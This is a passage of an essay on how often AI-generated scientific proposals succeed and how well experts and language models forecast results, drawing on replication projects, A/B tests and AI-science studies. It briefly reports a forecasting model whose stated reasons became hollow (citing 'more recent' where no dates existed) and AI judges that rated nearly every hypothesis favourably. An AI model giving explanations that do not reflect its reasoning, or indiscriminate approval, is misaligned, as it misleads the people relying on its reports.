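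Comparing two AI systems by their success rates is no easier. Suppose another system's designs bound only 10% of the time, well below Claude's rate. If that system had worked on harder targets, or without the specialist programs Claude used, the two rates would not show which system was better.

Biologists would expect some designs from a competent programme to bind, so even a perfect success rate for binders would only describe conventional proposals. Success rates for surprising proposals have to come from other evidence, and the longest record covers surprising claims made by people.

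### Surprising findings often fail a second test

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The replications used the original materials where possible, and enough participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Of the 97 studies with a statistically significant original result, 35 (36%) produced one again. The average effect was about half its original size. About half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did, so even within one discipline the estimated success rate can double or halve depending on which subfield it is based on.

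The team also rated how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24. If half of the studies had been surprising, that correlation would mean that about 24% of the surprising studies replicated and 48% of the others did. Surprise was a fairly weak warning sign, and many unsurprising results also failed to replicate.

Critics, including the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, objected that some repeats differed from the originals in important ways, so a failure did not always count against the original claim. Later projects took more care over this and still found many failures. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average, and 13 replicated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*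 (2026), Tyner and colleagues tested claims from 164 papers and got a significant result in the same direction for about half of them.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) had laboratories across Brazil repeat several dozen biomedical experiments and scored the results by five criteria set in advance. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

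All of these findings had already worked once and passed peer review. An untested surprising idea lacks that evidence, so it is presumably less likely to be right than the replication rates suggest.

### Most ideas that experts like also fail

Internet companies keep unusually complete records of how previously untested ideas perform. In an online controlled trial, or A/B test, a company randomly shows users either the current version of a page or a changed one, then compares the two on a measure such as sales or searches. The company logs every trial, including the failures, so its records are much less skewed toward successes than journals are.

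Ronny Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation programme for many years, compiled success rates from several companies in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), written with Deng and Vermeer. A trial counted as a success if it improved the measure it was meant to improve. About a third of trials succeeded across Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Success rates tend to be lower for products that teams have already spent years improving.

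Experts at the company had thought each of these ideas good enough to build, but between two-thirds and nine-tenths of them didn't work. A reviewer who gives a strange AI proposal a 5% chance of working may therefore be rating it not far below an ordinary idea from a good team at Airbnb.

Experts sometimes undervalue ideas that turn out to work. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Bing employee's suggestion to change how advertising headlines were displayed. Managers gave it a low priority, and nobody tested it for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that it would take little work to try. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and became the best revenue idea in Bing's history. Kohavi and Thomke tell this story because the result was exceptional among the thousands of trials Bing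 has run.

Kohavi is also known for applying Twyman's law, named after the audience researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." A bug at Bing once made its search results very poor, but it would have looked like a big success to anyone who checked only two metrics. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

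Bayes' rule explains the law. Suppose a trial detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly reports an improvement in 2.5% of other cases. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 32. If 8% of ideas work, as at Airbnb, a positive result is genuine 74% of the time. If the ideas are stranger and only 1% work, it is genuine 24% of the time. A second, independent positive trial raises that to 91%. So when a counterintuitive proposal seems to have worked, the next step is usually to look for bugs and then run the test again.

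### What happened when researchers carried out a model's ideas

The best comparison of human and AI research ideas comes from two linked studies at Stanford. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) to write up one idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. Si, Yang and Hashimoto then put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the AI.

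The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. But most of the human writers had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only around the top 43% of ideas they had ever had. Nobody yet knew whether any of the ideas worked.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to find out. Each researcher picked preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea from those topics. The AI agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. They each spent an average of 103 hours building the project and running the experiments, and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing who had thought of each idea.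 These were the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be clearly more effective, but afterwards the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure. This final difference is uncertain. It is significant on several measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one average per idea, the difference is not significant on any measure, so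 the AI ideas lost their lead but may not have been worse.

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, though (94 hours versus 113). More plausibly, the AI agent's ranking step selected ideas that read well. Reviewers tend to guess more generously about the results of a well-written proposal, but once the project is finished they can see the actual results. The study did not test this explanation directly.

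Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it, so the size of the drop may no longer hold. The study also doesn't give a success rate, since an effectiveness score of 4.1 out of 10 doesn't measure the share of ideas that beat the existing method. The more lasting finding is that reviewers' scores before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

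### Kosmos and an independent check

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, works with existing data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a question, and for up to 12 hours it alternates between analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. It then writes reports that link each statement to code or a publication. To measure accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or the literature, without seeing the code or paper Kosmos had cited.

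They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% for statements from the literature (23 of 28) and 57.9% for synthesis statements (11 of 19), in which Kosmos combined data and literature into an interpretation. Synthesis statements are the closest to new scientific proposals, and they are both the least accurate group and the smallest. With 19 statements, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

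The headline figure is also a poor base rate for hypotheses because one report contains many statements, most of them routine. A report with nine correct statements about which genes were active and one wrong explanation of why would score 90%, even though the explanation was the most important part.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) instead checked three whole hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared each with what random sets of genes would predict, and judged one supported, one uncertain and one false.

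The false hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weakly negative, and about three-quarters of random gene sets correlated at least as strongly. The uncertain hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did, but many random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients by just as much.

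The supported hypothesis concerned two genes in breast cancer cells, CDO1 and OGT. CDO1 activity before radiation predicted part of the cells' response with a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. OGT did no better than chance. Kosmos was therefore right on one in three of its hypotheses and one in four of its claims.

Both verdicts on the clearer cases deserve some doubt. Four cell lines can fall into only 24 possible orders, so a perfect correlation in one direction or the other would appear by luck one time in twelve, and it would be fairer to call that hypothesis unsupported than refuted. For CDO1, Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data in which Kosmos had found the gene, a limitation they acknowledge. Among thousands of genes, dozens would do as well as CDO1 by luck, and we should expect a system that looks for strong correlations to find one of them, so the hypothesis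 still needs a test on new cells.

### Drug candidates that people chose from a longer list

Researchers have tested proposals from Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin in the laboratory. Both systems use several AI agents to read papers and to propose and rank hypotheses. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis and colleagues asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Three of the five drugs they tested inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues used their system to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells clear debris in laboratory tests.

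The success rate of three out of five is for proposals that an AI system ranked highly and people found sensible. Experts chose which drugs to test from the co-scientist's ranked list, and Robin's developers also selected from its candidates. Any counterintuitive proposals were probably among the first they rejected. Si and colleagues add that each project tested only one or two ideas, which is too few for statistical conclusions about the systems.

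The test was also easy compared with the goal of treating patients. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, but few become treatments. A system's record of success in a dish is therefore the wrong reference class for a hospital that wants to know about success in patients, even when the disease is the same.

### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, biologists publicly disagreed about whether an AI system had succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first finding from the company's new biology laboratory. Claude had searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. It noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing tool, as a strange repeat in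 bacterial DNA.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that started from 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. 949 sessions of Claude ran for 21.5 hours without human input. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read. The announcement was based on one of those reports. The success rate could be one in 19 reports, one in 3,564 candidate families, or another figure if some of the other 18 reports also describe something real.

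It could also be zero, depending on what counts as a discovery. Laboratory tests showed that the virus copies the repeats into distinct short RNA molecules, which suggests that they have a use. But Anthropic's scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out its function (*Media Monitor*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed the work and called it "genuinely intriguing". Both views can be right, because Claude found something that deserves an experiment, which is success for a proposal. Nobody has yet done the experiment that would make it a biological discovery.

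It is harder to settle whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Mestre's team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team shared. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system and that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN he could not show that the company had taken his work.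 He thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

The dispute matters for base rates as well as for credit. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, concludes from the session transcripts that Claude found the repeats by looking at raw DNA. If so, Claude's success is evidence of how it will do on DNA that nobody has examined, even if Mestre saw the repeats first. But if a system has absorbed the answer from people, its success is little evidence of how it will do where no one knows the answer. Anyone keeping a record of an AI system's proposals should therefore define success before counting, and note which hits somebody had already found.

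### Why published successes overstate the rate

Suppose 10% of a system's proposals work, and its developers publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 proposals, readers see 80 successes and 90 failures. Even if every published result is reported accurately, readers conclude that the system is right 47% of the time.

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which they agree to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared these with ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which would explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

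AI proposals go through the same filter and a few more. Companies have a commercial reason to announce successes. Journalists prefer strange successes to strange failures, so people disproportionately remember the counterintuitive proposals that worked. Developers also usually choose the problems, and they tend to pick ones where they expect their system to do well. We can't calculate a success rate from a list of discoveries, such as the seven in the Kosmos paper, without knowing the number of attempts.

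The binder experiment is more informative than most because Anthropic reported the number of designs and the target for which every design failed. A laboratory can keep a similar record with almost no effort by writing down every proposal it tests and the result.

### Estimating a rate from a short record

A laboratory's own record will be short at first and may contain no successes. If a system has failed 30 times out of 30, its observed success rate is 0%, but that does not show that it can never succeed. The standard solution is to start with a rough prior for the success rate and update it as results come in.

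A convenient prior is the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion by means of two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, Beta(a, b) represents the opinion of someone who has already seen a successes and b failures. Its mean is a/(a + b). After n new tests with s successes, the distribution becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

Suppose the laboratory starts with Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 1/20, or 5%. This is a guess, a little below the rate for search ideas at Airbnb. After 0 successes in 30 tests, the distribution is Beta(1, 49) and the mean is 1/50, or 2%. The laboratory can now be 95% sure that the rate is below about 6%, compared with about 15% before the tests. If three of the 30 had succeeded, the mean would have risen to 4/50, or 8%.

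The drop from 5% to 2% can reverse a decision. If success would be worth 30 times the cost of a test, the break-even probability is 3.3%, so the laboratory was right to run the first tests but should now stop. If success would be worth 100 times the cost, it should continue testing. Under Beta(1, 49), there is a 38% chance of at least one success in the next 30 tests.

The prior affects the answer, so it is worth trying more than one. Someone with no opinion might start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and end up at 1/32, or 3.1%. Someone much surer of the original 5% might start from Beta(10, 190) and end up at 10/230, or 4.3%. These three people disagree about the case where the break-even probability is 3.3%, but more tests would bring their estimates closer together.

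The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent given the underlying rate, but thirty proposals from one AI system can easily be versions of the same idea. If they all fail because of one mistaken assumption, the laboratory has learned that the assumption is wrong but little about the system's other ideas, and it should count them as closer to one failure than to thirty.

### When pooling records misleads

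Any one field has few results, and pooling them works well only when the cases have similar success rates. Claude's overall success rate of 27% would be a very poor forecast for a new design against either maltose-binding protein or the target where 90% succeeded.

A pooled success rate can even rise when the rate in every field falls. Suppose an AI system made 100 proposals in chemistry last year, of which 40 worked, and 100 in medicine, of which 10 worked. Its overall rate was 25%. This year, it made 180 in chemistry, of which 63 worked, and 20 in medicine, of which one worked. Its rate fell from 40% to 35% in chemistry and from 10% to 5% in medicine, but its overall rate rose to 32% because more of its proposals were in chemistry, where proposals succeed more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An overseer who watches only the overall rate would reward the system despite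 its decline in both fields.

Old results cause a similar problem. A record that combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas with those of a model from late 2026 doesn't accurately describe either one. But starting a new record with each release would leave almost no data, since releases now come every few weeks.

A compromise is to take the prior from the wider class and update it with results from the narrow class. A laboratory could begin work on a new protein target with Beta(2.7, 7.3), which has a mean of 27% but only the weight of ten past designs. After three failures the estimate is still 21%, and after 90 failures it is 2.7%. The more success rates vary within the wider class, the less weight the prior should have. For binders the rates ran from 0% to 90%, so the laboratory should give past results on other targets little weight, which lets its own first results change the estimate quickly.

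Combining different fields in this way is harder to justify. A binder that binds, a web page that sells more and a psychology experiment that replicates are such different kinds of success that an average of their rates doesn't describe anything. The records still give a range for a first guess. Single-digit and low double-digit success rates are common even for ideas that experts like, so anyone who expects half of a system's untested hypotheses to work should have to produce a record that supports that rate.

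### Proposals that experts had rejected

There seems to be no good estimate of how often proposals succeed after experts have understood and rejected them, which is the rate that matters most here. The replication projects measured surprise in findings that had already worked once. The online trials tested ideas that someone wanted to build. In drug development, experts removed the candidates they disliked before testing began. People cite successes such as bacteria as the cause of ulcers or Bing's advertising headlines, but these examples don't show how many other rejected ideas would have failed.

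The Stanford study comes closest to an exception, because researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas regardless of what the first reviewers had thought of them. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were weakly correlated, which suggests that the less popular ideas did not do much worse than the popular ones. But the study covered only 43 ideas, and a low score from a reviewer is a much milder judgement than "that will never work".

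The success rate is unknown because laboratories rarely run experiments that their own experts have rejected. To measure it, a funder would have to record which proposals the experts turned down, run a random sample of them, and publish every result. Without random selection, someone would pick the most promising rejects. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because if the true rate is 2%, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no successes.

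## How well experts and AI models predict results in advance

Nobody knows how often rejected proposals would have succeeded, so a laboratory considering a strange idea usually asks an expert. If the expert says the idea won't work, the laboratory should lower its estimate of the chance of success by an amount that depends on how well experts predict results of that kind. AI models can now make these predictions too, and several studies have compared them with experts.

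### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were very good. They expected to disagree about when expert intuition can be trusted, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that cues an expert can notice go with particular outcomes. The expert also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

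Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

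Scientists who judge proposals get worse feedback than the nurses did. Results often take months or years. Usually nobody runs the proposals an expert rejects, so the expert can find out that an approved idea was bad but rarely that a rejected one was good.

Skill can also be narrower than a job title suggests. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, a pattern that Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". A chemist who reliably predicts familiar reactions may have no skill with an unfamiliar kind, and may not notice the difference. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their skill because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be highly consistent.

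### How much "this will not work" should count

A verdict is evidence, like the result of a cheap test, so it has a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{no}} = \frac{P(\text{expert says no} \mid \text{the idea works})}{P(\text{expert says no} \mid \text{the idea fails})}$$

Suppose a chemist judges 200 proposals and the laboratory runs all of them. Twenty work. She had rejected 8 of those 20 and 162 of the 180 that failed, so her rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.44 lowers the probability of success from 10% to 4.7%. Counting gives the same answer, since 8 of the 170 proposals she rejected worked. If a success is worth 50 times the cost of a test, the break-even probability is 2%. The rejected proposals are above that threshold, so the laboratory should run them too.

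Her "yes" is much stronger evidence. It has a likelihood ratio of 6, and 12 of the 30 proposals she approved worked.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much an expert's verdict tells a laboratory. The chemist was right 87% of the time, but someone who rejected every proposal would have been right 90% of the time, with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Rejections of counterintuitive proposals also carry little information, because almost every expert rejects them. If the chemist rejects 98% of the strange ideas that fail and 95% of those that work, the likelihood ratio is 0.97, and her rejection barely changes the odds that an idea will work. A laboratory can also count a rejection twice. If it takes its prior from a record of proposals that experts rejected, the prior already reflects the rejection.

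Like the base rate for rejected proposals, this ratio stays unknown until the laboratory runs some of the ideas the chemist turns down.

### Where experts predict well

Experts are fairly good at predicting whether a published finding will replicate. In a prediction market, scientists trade contracts that pay out if a repeat of a study succeeds, and the price serves as the group's probability. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four large replication projects. The models predicted success or failure with 70% accuracy, similar to the markets, and with 71% accuracy on a further project. If errors are equally common in both directions, a prediction of failure from a source that is 70% accurate has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, about the same as the chemist's "no". That is useful evidence, but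 a finding that started with a 50% chance of replicating would still have a 30% chance.

Pooled expert forecasts can also predict results very well. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

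*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind. It covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each version of a survey as many different Americans would, and took the difference between versions as its prediction. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. In 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the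 effects.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on 889 treatment effects from 39 economics papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training had ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were clearly more accurate than guessing zero or the average effect. But the mean squared error was 0.0218, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.15 standard deviations, nearly three times the median, so a few forecasts must have been far off.

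Most of these experiments measure how people respond to a message or a programme, and everyone gets daily feedback on how other people respond to things. Published findings also come with clues, such as sample size. These advantages probably explain some of the success and suggest that forecasts of an untried laboratory method will be worse. Forecasts can also correlate highly with results over hundreds of effects but miss the few surprising ones.

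### Where panels of experts did no better than chance

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed 25 natural language processing researchers pairs of methods from recent papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, each spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Counting only the answers of the most accurate person on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised this to 60%.

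Individual experts' answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of consensus, because five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The experts also tended to favor mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs labelled with the winner, and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Its lead over the experts was seven pairs, so the size of that lead is quite uncertain, but the 77% is much more certain because it is based on far more pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time performed at chance, even when they could read the same papers.

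In an earlier review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein discuss, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, simple formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8. Formulas have the advantage when the available cues only weakly predict the outcome, because they use the same cues in the same way every time and people don't.

A laboratory has to judge ideas that nobody has tried, so published papers are not quite the right test. Wen and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model predict whether each of 33 ideas would beat an existing method. The ideas came from the Stanford study in which researchers carried out human and AI proposals. The model got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and if most of the new ideas failed, always predicting that the existing method would win would also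 have been right more than half the time.

### Predictions for experiments that nobody had published

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models on fresh experiments. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed changes to working programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or predicting taxi fares. Half of the time, the models had to propose an improvement, and the other half, a change that looked reasonable but would make the score worse. Each model then carried out its own changes, in runs of at most 15 minutes each.

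This gave 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results. Five models then predicted the score from each program, the idea and the new code. To compare tasks, Bansal's team divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real results shared about half their variance. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Always predicting a worse score would have been right about 57% of the time, so the model showed real skill, but less than the 82% alone suggests. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which they rated on average only 0.01σ higher than the other models did, well within the margin of error.

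All five models underestimated large changes in score, as Bansal and colleagues conclude. For a real gain of 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict values closer to the average, and so will underestimate the changes that turn out to be large.

Someone choosing experiments needs to know what result to expect from a given prediction, which can be calculated from the published figures. For Opus 5.5, the slope of predictions against results was 0.61 and R² was 0.49, so the slope of results against predictions was 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. An idea with a predicted gain of 1σ therefore produced a gain of about 0.8σ on average. The same calculation gives about 0.6σ for Kimi K3. Although the models underestimated the biggest gains, the gains they predicted were somewhat too large on average, so a laboratory should discount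 their predictions before comparing them with the cost of a test.

### Why the top-ranked idea brings about 70% of the best idea's gain

A laboratory can also use R² to estimate roughly how much it loses by running only the idea that a model ranks first. Suppose predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve), with each measured in its own standard deviations from its mean. The correlation r between them is √R², or 0.7 for Opus 5.5, so an idea with prediction f has an expected result of rf.

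Let m be the average height of the highest of n ideas on this scale. The best idea has a result of m on average. The top-ranked idea has a prediction of m on average, and so an expected result of rm. The ratio is

$$\frac{\text{expected gain of the top-ranked idea}}{\text{expected gain of the best idea}} = \frac{rm}{m} = \sqrt{R^2}$$

With 100 ideas, m is about 2.5, so the best idea would beat the average by about 2.5 standard deviations. The idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would beat the average by about 1.75. Changing the number of ideas changes m, but the ratio of these two margins stays at about 0.7.

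| Model | R² | Correct direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

These shares measure gains over the average idea, not over the current program, so if the average idea makes things worse, achieving 70% of the gain may barely improve the program. The results also weren't normally distributed, since most ideas changed the score very little and a few changed it a lot. If nearly all the value lies in one rare idea, a model that predicts the ordinary ideas well can still miss it.

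The figures also pool eight tasks, while a laboratory usually chooses among ideas for one. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so its top-ranked ideas would bring 97% and 62% of the best gain. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on classifying leaves, where its top-ranked idea would bring only about 14%. Nobody could have known these numbers without running the experiments. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise because each idea was run only once, so even a perfect forecaster might have scored well below 1.

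### Training forecasters on leaderboards

A laboratory can also train a small model to forecast results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners from 724 public leaderboards, which list how different methods score on the same benchmark. They showed the model each test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it chose the winner both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, scored between 20% and 25% before training and 77.1% after. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training.

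The training and test ideas behind the 77.1% came from the same years, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts future results. A separate test used results from 2024 onwards on leaderboards outside language processing, such as those for speech synthesis and the properties of molecules. The trained versions of Qwen3-8B mostly scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Training helped the small model a lot in language processing, but in other fields it was at most a few points ahead of a general model.

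One version of the model learned to give reasons before its answer. It did best on the other fields and also got 67.5% on the test set that Wen and colleagues built. But during training its reasons shrank to remarks like one idea being "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. A forecaster can be fairly accurate and still give worthless explanations, so a reviewer shouldn't judge a forecast by how good its explanation sounds.

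### Predicting what scientists like

Another kind of model learns to match scientists' opinions, which are much easier to collect than the real results that the forecasters so far had to match. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in those preprints. Those who responded rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

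Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses on the same scale, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any measure. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the AI judges scored almost everything a little above the middle. Telling the judges to use the extremes of the scale barely helped. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). This is consistent with the lack of favouritism in the experiments on dog breeds and taxi fares, because those models had to predict a measured score. The judges were all older models, and newer ones may do better. But if a judge approves nearly everything, its verdict has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does the verdict of an expert who rejects everything.

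Bao and colleagues then trained a model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses in biology, it correctly identified the one a scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. Language models without this training that compared pairs directly were right 53% to 61% of the time. For comparison, the team found that two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time in reviews from 46 conferences.

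None of this measures whether the hypotheses are true, because nobody tested them. The 67% for probability means the model can often guess which hypothesis a scientist *thinks* is more probable. Suppose scientists pick the true one of two hypotheses 60% of the time, and the model matches their choice 67% of the time, with mismatches unrelated to whether the scientists are right. The model then picks the true one 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.4 = 53% of the time. A model that always matched the scientists would still reach only 60%, and it would have been at chance on the pairs where the language-processing experts were at chance. GPT-4.1 did better than those experts because it learned from results instead of opinions.

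A model that copies the scientists' judgments would also reproduce their preferences. How probable they thought a hypothesis was affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did, and they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower than other scientists did. Filtering proposals with such a model would remove the counterintuitive ones first, whether or not they would work.

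### Ideas that the proposer expected to fail

The forecasters trained on results have a related weakness. Their examples came from papers and leaderboards, so nearly all were ideas that someone had thought worth developing and publishing. Ideas that experts rejected at once hardly appear. A model trained this way may rank plausible ideas well without having learned anything about which implausible ones succeed.

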